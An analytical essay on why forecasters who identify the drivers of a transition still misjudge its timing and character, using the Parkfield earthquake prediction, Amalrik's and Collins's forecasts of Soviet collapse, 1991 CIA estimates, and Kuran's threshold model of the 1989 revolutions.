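# Why forecasters who identify the right driving forces still misjudge how transitions unfold

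## What a forecast of a transition has to get right

In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay in the West arguing that the Soviet Union would collapse between 1980 and 1985, after a long war with China. He expected popular discontent, hostility among the nationalities and a leadership unable to reform itself to bring it down. The Soviet Union did break up under pressures of that kind, but in 1991 and without a war with China. The breakup was also far more peaceful than Amalrik had expected, as Charles King wrote in an essay republished by Al Majalla.

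In a transition, a country, an economy or a technology moves from one settled arrangement to another. Forecasters usually start from the causes, such as a stagnant economy or a falling price, because these are often visible for decades beforehand. A forecast based on causes contains several claims, and it helps to separate them before asking whether any forecaster was right.

### Drivers, triggers, arrival and character

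A driver is a lasting pressure that makes a transition more likely, such as declining wages, mounting public debt, or a technology that gets cheaper every year. A trigger is the particular event that sets the transition off once the drivers are in place. In *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals* (2011), Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argued that the structural pressures behind political upheavals build up slowly and can be forecast, whereas a trigger such as the self-immolation of a Tunisian fruit vendor, which began the Arab revolts, is very hard and perhaps impossible to predict.

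A trigger differs from a driver in what it would have done on its own. Assassinations and riots also happen in stable countries without causing a transition. Size has little to do with the distinction, since a trigger can be as large as a famine and a driver can be too slight to notice in any single year.

Arrival covers whether a transition happens and when it starts. Character covers how it unfolds, and it has five parts. Speed is the time from the start until the new arrangement settles. Britain widened the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1869 but reached full enfranchisement only in 1928, so that transition took nearly a century. Violence is the force people use and the number who die. Orderliness is the degree to which the change runs through existing institutions and rules. Violence and disorder often go together, but not always. Plotters can overturn a constitution without firing a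 shot, and a disciplined army can kill many people under lawful orders. Sequence is the order in which things change, such as which province secedes first or which industry first adopts a machine. Result is the arrangement in place at the end.

### Scoring the parts separately

Seismologists have had to be strict about what counts as a prediction, because earthquake predictions attract cranks. The United States Geological Survey says a prediction must specify a date and time, a location and a magnitude. Its best-known attempt to meet that standard was at Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas Fault in California, where moderate earthquakes had occurred about once every 22 years. In 1985 two seismologists, Bakun and Lindh, predicted another of about magnitude 6 on the same stretch of the fault by 1993.

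The earthquake of 28 September 2004 had the predicted magnitude and struck near Parkfield, within a dense network of instruments that researchers had set out to record it, as *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) describes. The forecast was right about place and size, but the earthquake came eleven years after the forecast window had closed. It also began differently from earlier ones. According to the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes each followed a magnitude 5 foreshock by 17 minutes, while the 2004 earthquake had no foreshock.

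The USGS history of the Parkfield project describes the 1985 prediction as unusually precise, but Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, judged it a failure for reasons beyond the earthquake's lateness. They argued that the 2004 event "differed in character" from the one predicted, that a simple null hypothesis would have led anyone to expect the 2004 event, and that the prediction was too vague in several important respects to count as one. Both descriptions can be fair, because a forecast may give exact figures for some things and leave open what would count as the same kind of event.

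Forecasts about societies leave much more open. In 2010 Turchin forecast that crises would strike across the rich countries in 2020. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which Turchin co-authored, calls this forecast "lamentably accurate". There is a reasonable case that it correctly predicted when crises would arrive, but it specified almost nothing about what they would be like, so 2020 could have gone in a great many different ways and still fit the forecast.

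Each detail a forecaster adds increases the risk of error. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of being right about the date of a transition and the same chance on each of the five parts of its character. If the six are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The detailed forecast is therefore much more likely to be wrong somewhere than one that gives only the date, even when the forecaster is equally skilled at both.

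### Why the date stays open

Even a forecaster who knew all the drivers of a transition could not predict its exact date. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three co-authors, compares the problem to a house on a hillside. Structural engineers cannot predict exactly when the house will slide, but they can use the slope, soil, foundations and storms to estimate how fast the risk grows.

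The arithmetic starts from the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Call it *f*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *f*. If *f* stays the same every year, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *T* times, and the cumulative risk, the chance that the event happens at some point in those years, is whatever remains:

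cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and his co-authors give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People tend to misjudge this intuitively, either by adding the yearly chances to get 100% or by averaging them to get 1%.

A forecaster might know that a regime's drivers give it exactly a 5% chance of collapse every year. The chance of collapse is then 40% within ten years, 64% within twenty and 92% within fifty. The median wait is about 13.5 years, the value of *T* for which 0.95^*T* = 0.5. There is a one-in-ten chance that the collapse happens within about 2 years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than about 45.

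| Yearly hazard | 10% risk reached after | 50% risk reached after | 90% risk reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 5 years | 34 years | 114 years |
| 5%, constant | 2 years | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| 10%, constant | 1 year | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| 1%, rising by one point a year | 4 years | 11 years | 20 years |

In the three constant rows, the last figure is always about 22 times the first. Stronger pressure brings the whole range nearer but leaves it just as wide in proportion. If the hazard really is constant at 5%, the median remaining wait after ten quiet years is still 13.5 years.

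The range is so wide that the usual practice of judging forecasters by whether they got the date right works badly. Someone who knew the 5% figure and sensibly named the fourteenth year, give or take two, would be wrong about seven times in eight, so one missed date is weak evidence that a forecaster misread the drivers. But forecasters can easily abuse this as an excuse, because a forecast with no deadline can never fail. The formula gives a rough deadline of 45 years. If the event hasn't happened by then, either the forecaster had bad luck of a kind that occurs one time in ten, or the 5% was too high.

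A constant hazard is often a poor assumption. When drivers accumulate, as debts or grievances do, the hazard should climb. The last row of the table shows a hazard that starts at 1% and rises by a percentage point each year. The range is narrower, from about 4 years to 20, but still wide, and the forecaster now has to know how fast the hazard is rising as well as where it started. Tetlock and his co-authors raise the same difficulty about borders and secession, where the risk may speed up in some periods and slow down in others.

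At Parkfield, scientists could measure the driver of an earthquake directly but still could not tell when the earthquake would happen. Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California*, reported that most of the data pointed to a constant buildup of strain, the deformation of rock that an earthquake releases. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 shock led to a 72-hour public warning that gave a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake, but none occurred in that time.

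Where scientists have a record of past earthquakes, the USGS converts their average rate into a probability for the coming years, using the method set out above. An average of one earthquake every 22 years gives a hazard of about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 was about 34%, but the prediction gave that window 95% confidence. The extra confidence came from the apparent regularity of the earlier earthquakes. If the hazard is instead a constant 4.5% a year, about one gap in six lasts at least 38 years, so the gap between 1966 and 2004 was unremarkable.

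### Who will act, and how

Forecasters can at least try to calculate when a transition will happen. Its character depends much more on what particular people decide to do, and forecasters can infer little about those decisions from the pressures behind them. A government that runs short of revenue can borrow, raise taxes, stop paying its soldiers or call a parliament, and each response to the same shortage makes different enemies.

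The work of Turchin's circle is useful here because these researchers have every reason to stress the drivers. Their structural-demographic theory attributes crises to three pressures: falling living standards among ordinary people, too many aspirants for too few elite positions, and a state in financial distress. They combine measures of the three into an index of political stress and expect upheaval to become more likely as the index rises. Hoyer and Whitehouse write that the theory does not cover what form the crisis will take or how severe it will be. They compare the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, with a narrow stem of similar pressures opening into a broad fan of outcomes.

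The outcomes of crises vary widely. The group has assembled 168 historical crises and graded them by how many of 15 possible consequences occurred. France in the Wars of Religion of the late sixteenth century is near the severe end, with repeated civil war, massacres, the assassination of Henry III and more than three million deaths from violence, famine and disease. A few societies near the other end came through with reform, including England during Chartism, a mass movement for political rights, and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century.

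In the American case, the form of the transition changed while the pressure behind it stayed high. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authorities first sent troops against striking workers in Colorado and elsewhere, before a coalition including J.P. Morgan, John Rockefeller and President Theodore Roosevelt began to back safety rules, wage guarantees and collective bargaining. The paper contrasts this with fourteenth-century Egypt, where the Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague by spending heavily on monuments to themselves, and civil war followed. A forecaster with perfect figures on wages and public debt would still have had to guess what kind of elite was in charge.

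Most of the 168 crises ended badly, so the historical record supports a forecaster who expects a bad ending. But the specific consequences were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, according to Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), who conclude in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that there is no "typical" crisis. If that is right, predicting one consequence correctly gives a forecaster little help with the next, and multiplying the chances, as in the 70% example, is more accurate than it looks. The database covers only periods that the researchers had already identified as crises, so it is a poor guide to how often the same pressures did not lead to a crisis.

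Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, put structural explanations to a harder test by forecasting events that the models had not seen. Explanations based on openings in the political system did better than those based on popular grievances, modernization or the resources available to organizers. When they combined the strongest variables to forecast the major nonviolent uprisings of 2011 and 2012, the results were mixed, and they took this as a reason to give more weight to what people choose to do and less to background conditions. Two years is a short test, and 2011 was unusual because revolts spread from one Arab country to the next. Even so, the models were forecasting only the onset of one kind of uprising, not its speed, order of events or result.

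### Transformative AI

The same division applies to artificial intelligence. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Readers tended to imagine something much smaller, so Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

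The definition specifies only the size of the change. A transformation could meet it whether it took two years or fifty, and whether it was peaceful or catastrophic. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance that someone would develop such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which is about half a percent a year or higher if the hazard is constant. That forecast covers only when such AI might arrive, and is compatible with almost any kind of transition.

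## The end of the Soviet Union: Amalrik, Collins and the war that did not come

Andrei Amalrik was 31 when his essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* reached Western readers. Moscow State University had expelled him for arguing that Norse traders, not Slavs, founded the first Russian state, and the authorities had already exiled him once to Siberia. He thought a Soviet citizen who could describe the country from inside would interest foreign specialists as much as a talking fish would interest a zoologist. As Charles King recounts in the article that Al Majalla republished, Amalrik set ideology aside because he thought leftists, nationalists and liberals hardly agreed among themselves. He asked instead which groups change would threaten, which groups wanted it, and how the state would manage the conflict between them.

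### A stalemate and a war

Scientists, engineers, writers and managers had the most to gain from change. Amalrik called them the middle class and thought they had little strength. According to Rachinskaya and Koryakov's *Will Russia Continue to Exist?* (1970), a pair of reviews from the Russian émigré press in New York, he counted 738 people who had signed letters of protest. Nearly half were scientists and only 6% were workers, or about 44 workers in a country of some 240 million people. He argued that scholars had little gift for political action, that decades of repression had removed the people who had it, and that everyone had the outlook of an obedient official because everyone worked for the state.

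The bureaucracy above them wanted only to keep its place. It had got rid of its ablest members, no longer believed its own ideology, and could neither return to Stalin's methods nor bring itself to reform. Amalrik wrote that, in theory, two such passive groups could face each other for a very long time. He thought even less of the workers and peasants, who in his view took freedom to mean disorder and justice to mean that nobody should live better than they did. Time's *An Apocalyptic View of Russia's Future* quotes his comparison of the state to a man holding a tommy gun to the stomach of another man whose hands are raised. Eventually the gunman will tire and lower the gun, and anarchy will follow.

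Since neither side would move first, Amalrik looked abroad for something that would force change. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed along the Ussuri River in 1969, and he believed that the Kremlin was replacing its dead ideology with an aggressive nationalism. He predicted that China would attack between 1975 and 1980, once it had a credible nuclear arsenal, and that the United States, by then on tolerable terms with Beijing, would not help Moscow. The war would become a long guerrilla conflict along an enormous border. Moscow would have to move its main forces east, Germany would reunify, and the countries of Eastern Europe would throw off Soviet control.

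Amalrik expected nationalism to grow next among the non-Russian peoples of the Soviet Union itself, first in the Baltic, the Caucasus and Ukraine, and later in Central Asia and along the Volga. As Rachinskaya and Koryakov quote him, he expected some Communist Party officials in the republics to lead these movements, hoping that independence would spare them the general chaos and preserve their privileges. The Kremlin would send troops against rioters in Russian cities, and the army would start to fall apart. A battlefield defeat or a disturbance in Moscow would bring down the regime between 1980 and 1985.

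Amalrik expected the end to be so bloody that the revolutions of 1905 and 1917 would look idyllic beside it. But Time reported that he also described a milder ending, in which some of the republics might form a loose federation like the British Commonwealth if enough of the middle class kept some influence. Reeve (1970), in *New Notes from Underground*, a review of the American edition, notes that Amalrik put violent revolution and peaceful federation side by side and added that possibly neither would happen. Amalrik also admitted that he was relying on observation and reflection rather than research. He gave no odds, and reviewers in 1970 took the war and the bloodshed to be his forecast.

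### Collins's map of the empire

The American sociologist Randall Collins also expected the Soviet Union to break up, but he worked from borders, populations and output and paid almost no attention to Soviet society. In the theory he published in 1978, a government's power is its ability to bring more force to any point on its territory than a rival can. Brzechczyn's *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two forecasts of the end of communism, sets out the theory's five principles. Larger and richer states expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. States with few neighbors and natural borders, which Collins called marchlands, have an advantage over states with rivals on several sides. A state in the middle that faces many enemies breaks up over time, as medieval Germany and Italy did. Marchland states absorb the states between them or turn them into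 buffers. Finally, an empire disintegrates when military control costs more than it can afford, and ruling foreign peoples makes this worse by sharpening national hatreds and weakening the army's morale.

Collins thought these principles explained Russia's rise as well as its coming fall. Moscow began as a small principality on the northeastern edge of Russian settlement, with fewer neighbors than its competitors, and between about 1390 and 1520 it absorbed them. After the Second World War the Soviet Union had lost the advantage of having few neighbors, with NATO on one side, China on another and the United States across the water from Siberia. It had also lost its advantage in size. In the 1970s the Soviet bloc had 478 million people, against 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. Its output was about $1.03 trillion, against $3.8 trillion for NATO alone.

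From this Collins forecast that the empire would split into smaller countries, but only after a military defeat or a political crisis, and that the breakup would then accelerate. He expected the split to follow the borders of the fifteen Soviet republics. In practice the republics had no independence, because Moscow controlled the army, the money and the economic plan. But they had their own governments and kept national identities alive, so a weakened center would leave fifteen states ready to separate. Collins did not expect a popular uprising, because he thought surveillance and indoctrination worked. He expected strong separatist movements to appear only once the center had begun to fail.

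He was much vaguer about timing. Collins (1986), in *The future decline of the Russian Empire*, wrote that geopolitical patterns take from fifty years to several centuries to unfold, so the theory could date a collapse to within decades at best. Accounts of the forecast also differ on its timing. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, gives it as a collapse within 30 to 50 years, while Brzechczyn quotes the 1986 chapter as placing a long fragmentation in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. Counted from 1980, when Collins first gave the forecast in lectures, Tsirel's range puts the collapse in 2010 at the earliest.

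The lectures went down badly with Sovietologists, with liberals who favored disarmament and with Russian dissidents who did not want Americans to think the Soviet Union weak. The text appeared only in 1986. In 1995 Collins cited it as proof that sociologists can predict such events. He was disputing the economist Timur Kuran's argument that revolutions come as a surprise because people hide their real opinions. On a sociologists' mailing list that year, Sanderson (1995), in *re*, confirmed that the prediction came before the event but suspected it might have been luck.

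There is some reason to share the suspicion. Turchin reports in *Russia Geography and Empire* that his mathematical models of the theory of imperial overstretch did not produce imperial decline. The best part of Collins's forecast, the split along republican borders, does not depend on the theory. Anyone who knew the Soviet constitution and took it seriously could have made the same prediction.

### What happened between 1985 and 1991

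In 1984 KGB jailers reminded the dissident Natan Sharansky that Amalrik was dead and the Soviet Union still existed. Sharansky tells the story in a passage that *Notes on Andrei Amalrik* reproduces. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985.

Gorbachev set out to repair the Soviet system with more open debate, contested elections and partial economic reform. He withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 he promised to cut the army by half a million men and to take 50,000 of them out of Eastern Europe. The Communist governments there fell in 1989. Fischer writes in *At Cold War's End*, a collection of declassified American intelligence papers, that their fall encouraged the Soviet republics to seek sovereignty and then independence, while the economy declined steeply.

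In the summer of 1991 Gorbachev was negotiating with the republics' leaders over a treaty that would give them much of the central government's power. Hardliners who had watched the loss of Eastern Europe tried to stop the treaty in August by seizing power. Kachurovskaya and Fishman (2016), in *Russia's Brightest Moment*, remark that there were no revolutionaries in Moscow that month, "only counter-revolutionaries." According to Wikipedia's *1991 Soviet coup d'état attempt*, the coup was over in two days. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, led the resistance and emerged as the most powerful politician in the country.

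The republics' leaders now had more to gain from leaving than from any treaty. Leonid Kravchuk, who had run ideology for the Ukrainian Communist Party, became president of an independent Ukraine in December. That month he, Yeltsin and the leader of Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. In Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan the men who had headed the republican Communist parties stayed on as presidents.

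| | Amalrik, 1969 | Collins, 1980–86 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | War with China | Military defeat or political crisis | Reform from above, then a failed coup |
| Date | 1980–85 | 2010 at the earliest | 1991 |
| Speed | About five years from the start of the war | Accelerating, but over decades or centuries | About two years from the fall of the Berlin Wall, four months from the coup |
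| Order | Eastern Europe, then the Baltic, the Caucasus and Ukraine, then Central Asia and the Volga | Along the borders of the fifteen republics | Eastern Europe, then the Baltic and the Caucasus, Ukraine, and Central Asia last |
| Violence | Worse than 1917 | War, as with nearly all changes of borders | A few deaths in Moscow, several regional wars |

Amalrik expected the Soviet Union to collapse 11 to 16 years after he wrote, but it took 22. Collins expected the collapse to take at least 30 years from his first lectures, but it took 11. Waiting times vary widely even when the hazard rate is known, so we can infer little from either error about whether they understood the causes.

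Both did much better on the order of events. King calls Amalrik's sequence "exactly correct," which is slightly generous because the peoples of the Volga stayed inside Russia. Amalrik's remark about party officials who would leave to save their positions is more impressive, since few people in 1969 looked for separatists inside the Communist Party. He also correctly predicted German reunification, an association of former republics under Russian influence, and a mixture of Soviet ritual and local despotism in Central Asia.

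### Whether Amalrik had the right drivers

It is too simple to say that Amalrik identified the right driving forces but the wrong trigger, because in his essay the war with China also creates some of those forces. It empties Eastern Europe of Soviet troops, ruins the economy and exhausts the population. Of the four pressures King finds in the essay, weariness with expansion and economic hardship both come from the fighting. The other two, violent repression of unrest and the flight of officials in the republics, could operate without a war.

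Amalrik's first reviewers disagreed about how much his forecast depended on the war. Kirkus Reviews (1970) treated the war as the final blow to a regime with deeper problems. Reeve read Amalrik as saying that no internal change was possible without it. Reeve seems closer, because in Amalrik's account of the stalemate the middle class is helpless and the bureaucracy wants nothing to change, so somebody else has to act.

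King suggests that the war in Afghanistan served as a substitute for the war Amalrik predicted. It drained money and legitimacy, but it tied down roughly 100,000 Soviet troops, not the main forces Amalrik had in mind, and the last of those troops left Afghanistan before any Eastern European government fell. Soviet forces left Eastern Europe because Gorbachev chose to withdraw them. Amalrik also wrote little about the economy in his essay, and Reeve complained that it contained no economic material. Yet economic decline did more than any foreign enemy to persuade the Soviet leadership that it had to reform.

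Amalrik's largest error was about the Soviet leadership. He believed that the regime thought itself perfect and would never change of its own accord, but its own leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to dismantle it. Amalrik's image of a tired gunman lowering his weapon fits these events better than the war with China he predicted. The state loosened its grip without a Chinese attack, and the sequence of departures he had expected followed. He had identified roughly half of the drivers and had a good sense of how the parts of the empire would behave once the center weakened, but he was wrong about what would weaken it.

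### American intelligence at short range

American intelligence analysts were forecasting the same collapse much closer to the event. In November 1990 the agencies judged that, over the coming year, continued deterioration short of anarchy was roughly as likely as not, and they gave anarchy, military intervention and real improvement one chance in five or less each. They thought a coup much less likely still, because plotters would have to coordinate many units in secret, the armed forces were politically divided, senior officers had professional scruples, and the public might resist in large numbers.

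Nine months later the head of the KGB, the defense minister and several colleagues attempted a coup anyway. The analysts had listed good reasons why a coup would fail, some of which did help to defeat this one, but they had treated them as reasons why nobody would attempt one. William Odom, a senior American army intelligence officer, had reasoned the same way about Gorbachev in 1987. *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (Lipset and Bence, 1994) quotes a passage in which Odom gave Gorbachev virtually no chance of controlling a fundamental change in the Soviet system and inferred that he must be aiming at something smaller. In both cases the forecasters assumed that the people involved saw their own prospects as clearly as outsiders did.

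By the spring of 1991 the White House was asking about particular events. On 10 April Gompert and Hewett (1991), in *The Gorbachev Succession*, asked the CIA to analyze the potential triggers of a change of leader. On 25 April the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis, under George Kolt, wrote a memorandum for Hewett, "The Soviet Cauldron," which Fischer reprints. It listed events that could set off an explosion, including riots, a bungled crackdown and the death of Gorbachev or Yeltsin, and called an organized attempt to restore dictatorship the most fateful.

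The memorandum then described how such an attempt would go. The plotters would begin in Moscow by arresting or killing Yeltsin, seizing the media and banning gatherings. They would form a committee of national salvation, "probably under a less sullied name," and promise tough but temporary measures. The analysts named Vladimir Kryuchkov of the KGB, the defense minister Dmitry Yazov and General Valentin Varennikov among those making preparations. Some 50,000 troops had moved smoothly into Moscow on 28 March, which suggested to the analysts that a command structure already existed. They thought even short-term success was far from assured, because few units were reliable and the force would lose cohesion if the democrats refused to give way.

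In August all three men took part in the coup. The plotters, who called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency, closed newspapers and sent tanks into Moscow, but they failed to arrest Yeltsin, and the troops did not attack the crowds around his headquarters. The forecast, made four months earlier, was very good on how the transition would unfold.

The same analysts were much less accurate beyond the coup. They expected an attempted dictatorship to be bloodier than martial law in Poland in 1981. They thought the most likely result "for the end of this decade, if not earlier" was a handful of independent states alongside a confederation of the remaining republics, including Russia. The whole union was gone within eight months. A CIA paper in May had come closer on the speed of change. As quoted in Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated*, it forecast a major shift of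 power to the republics within a year unless a coup blocked it.

In June the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union "in its present form" would not last another five years. They described four possible futures, two of which involved a breakup. In the one they called system change, the old order gives way with relatively little violence, six republics leave, and the other nine stay together in a loose union. In the one they called fragmentation, every republic goes its own way amid civil wars and famine. Six months later the union broke up completely, as in fragmentation, but with a level of violence close to that of system change. None of the four futures matched this outcome because the analysts had assumed that a complete breakup would be violent.

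Berkowitz and Richelson think the record vindicates the CIA, and it does on the direction of events. Fischer is more accurate about the rest when he writes that the estimates often foresaw an event but misjudged how long it would take. The Cauldron memorandum was precise because CIA analysts knew which officials were making speeches, moving troops and forcing colleagues to retire. Nobody could have had this information in 1969 or 1980, and it was out of date within months.

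### Why so few people died in 1991

According to Lipset and Bence, even scholars who knew the Soviet system well would have found it implausible that leaders who had risen through the party would take such daring steps, that the rest of the hierarchy would resist so little, and that it would all happen so peacefully.

Amalrik's own argument partly explains why the war did not come. An official in Kyiv or Tashkent who could keep his position by leaving the union had little reason to fight for or against it. Amalrik saw this incentive but still predicted a bloodbath. The republics that Collins described made leaving even easier, because each had a government, a capital and a border, and the new states adopted those borders.

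The center also had few means of resisting. Analysts had warned in April that few troops would carry out repression and that any move against Yeltsin would leave loyal troops spread thin across other cities. Gorbachev disliked open force, though not consistently. Soviet troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius that January, and he punished nobody senior for either.

Yugoslavia is a useful check on these explanations because it was also a Communist federation of republics whose leaders stood to gain from independence. It broke up in the same years, and its wars killed well over 100,000 of its roughly 23 million people. The leaders of Serbia, the largest republic, had the backing of most of the army and fought over the borders and the Serbs who lived beyond them. Yeltsin wanted Russia out of the union and accepted the existing borders, even though they left some 25 million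 ethnic Russians in other countries. So convenient borders and self-interested officials were not enough to keep the peace. Much depended on what Yeltsin wanted, and nobody could have learned that by studying the empire's resources or discontents in 1969 or 1980.

### How long the peace has to last

The breakup was peaceful in Moscow, Kyiv and Minsk. Armenians and Azerbaijanis had been killing one another over Nagorno-Karabakh since 1988, and full-scale war there between 1992 and 1994 raised the death toll to perhaps 30,000. A civil war in Tajikistan from 1992 to 1997 killed at least 20,000 people, and some estimates are several times higher. Fighting broke out in Georgia and Moldova. Russia invaded Chechnya in 1994 and again in 1999, and tens of thousands died. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In February 2022 it launched a full-scale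 invasion of Ukraine, beginning the largest war in Europe since 1945.

Whether Amalrik was wrong about violence depends on the end date chosen. At the end of 1991 he looks badly wrong. By 1997 he looks right that violence would follow national lines but still badly wrong about its scale. Even the highest estimates for all the post-Soviet wars of the 1990s come to a few hundred thousand deaths, while the Russian civil war, which he expected the collapse to surpass, killed several million. After 2022 that judgment is less secure. Lipset and Bence wrote in 1994 that the transition might still lead to violence "on an immense scale," but held that this would not make what had already happened any less exceptional. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Will Russia Survive Until 2084?* (2022) returns to Amalrik's question and suggests that defeat in Ukraine could bring chaos in Russia at least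 as great as that of the Soviet collapse, as though the process he described were still going on.

It is fairer to judge a forecast of war over the period it implies than over an open-ended one, because some war will occur sooner or later on the territory of any former empire. Amalrik described a violent collapse, so the right window is a few years on either side of 1991, and by that standard he vastly overestimated the violence. Collins wrote about patterns that last for decades and about borders that seldom move without war, so the wars in Chechnya and Ukraine count in his case. His forecast that the decline would involve war looks better now than it did in 1995.

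The time horizon matters just as much for short-range forecasts. In November 1991 American intelligence agencies warned that the coming winter would bring the worst civil disorder in the region since the Bolsheviks had consolidated power. Russia and Ukraine got through the winter without the social explosion the analysts feared. Their estimate also named the most likely trouble spots, including the Caucasus, the Dnestr region of Moldova and the Chechen-Ingush republic. Within Ukraine it picked out Crimea, where 67% of the population was Russian, and the Donbas. Fighting reached the Dnestr within months and Chechnya in three years, but war did not reach Crimea and the Donbas for more than 22 years.

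## Eastern Europe in 1989: why the speed came as a surprise

Amalrik had expected the countries of Eastern Europe to throw off Soviet control while Moscow's troops were fighting China. They did so in peacetime, mostly within seven months. In June 1989 the Polish trade union Solidarity won all but one of the seats open to it in a partly free election, and by late August Poland had a prime minister from outside the Communist Party. Hungary's Communists negotiated with the opposition over the summer, opened the border with Austria in September and dissolved their party in October.

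Thousands of East Germans left through Hungary, and others began to march at home. Erich Honecker, who had led East Germany for 18 years, resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The next day Bulgaria's party leaders removed Todor Zhivkov after 35 years in power. In Czechoslovakia police beat student marchers on 17 November, and the Communists gave up their monopoly on power twelve days later. Protests in Romania began on 15 December. Nicolae Ceaușescu fled on the 22nd, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, who was in Prague in November, joked that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia.

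The pressures for change were well known. These economies had stagnated, few people still believed the official ideology, and Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. But hardly anyone expected a change so fast or so peaceful. A review in The New York Review of Books reports a poll from early 1990 in which the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans whether, a year before, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes, but not so fast, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. Because people tend to overestimate in hindsight how much they foresaw, the true share who expected it was probably even smaller.

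### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation for such surprises in April 1989, before any of these governments fell. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) draws on the French Revolution, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79. Kuran was struck that the revolutionaries had been as surprised as their enemies. A few weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before Russia had its revolution. In December 1978, the month before the Shah left Iran, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

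Even the people organizing the revolution were surprised, which suggests that poor intelligence was not the only cause. Kuran concluded that the relevant facts were hidden from everyone. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they show to others. Preference falsification means showing a public preference that differs from the private one because of social or political pressure. When many people do this, each of them sees what looks like a loyal population and goes on pretending to be part of it.

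The model places each private preference, *x*, on a scale from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. In public, everyone has to side with one or the other. If *S* is the share of people whom someone expects to side with the opposition, the two choices are worth:

siding with the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

siding with the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

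The functions *f* and *F* stand for reputation, which covers everything other people can give or take away, from friendship and promotion to a prison sentence. As each side grows, it can reward its supporters better. *N* stands for integrity, the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks. Neither line includes the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs.

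A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which the two lines are equal. Suppose, for simplicity, that all three functions start from the same level and rise one for one with the quantity in brackets. The lines are then equal when *S* = 1 − *x*. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 will join the opposition when 20% of the population has joined, and someone at 0.5 will wait for half. If the government adds a punishment for disloyalty worth *b*, every threshold rises by *b*/2. If it drops the punishment, every threshold falls by the same amount, even though nobody's private preference has changed. Gorbachev's signals that Soviet troops would stay in their barracks had roughly this effect in countries whose governments depended on those troops.

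Kuran's model therefore separates drivers sharply from triggers. Growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. A revolution starts only if thresholds fall, as they can when a threat weakens, or if people suddenly expect many more others to protest. Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence.

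### Ten people

*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) illustrates the argument with a society of ten people. A threshold sequence lists, in ascending order, the percentage of the population that must be in open opposition before each person will join. Society A has the sequence 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10%. It stays there because everyone else has a threshold of at least 20%.

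Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad experience with an official, and their threshold drops to 10. That person joins, which makes 20%, and the other person with a threshold of 20 follows. That makes 30%, which is enough for the next person, and so on until 90% have joined and only the person with a threshold of 100 holds out.

Society B differs in one place. Its sequence is 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100, and open opposition is also 10%. If the person waiting for 20% has the same bad experience and joins at 10%, opposition rises to 20%. The next two people are both waiting for 30%, so opposition stops growing.

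| | Threshold sequence | Average threshold | Open opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 10% |
| A after | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 90% |
| B before | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 48 | 10% |
| B after | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 20% |

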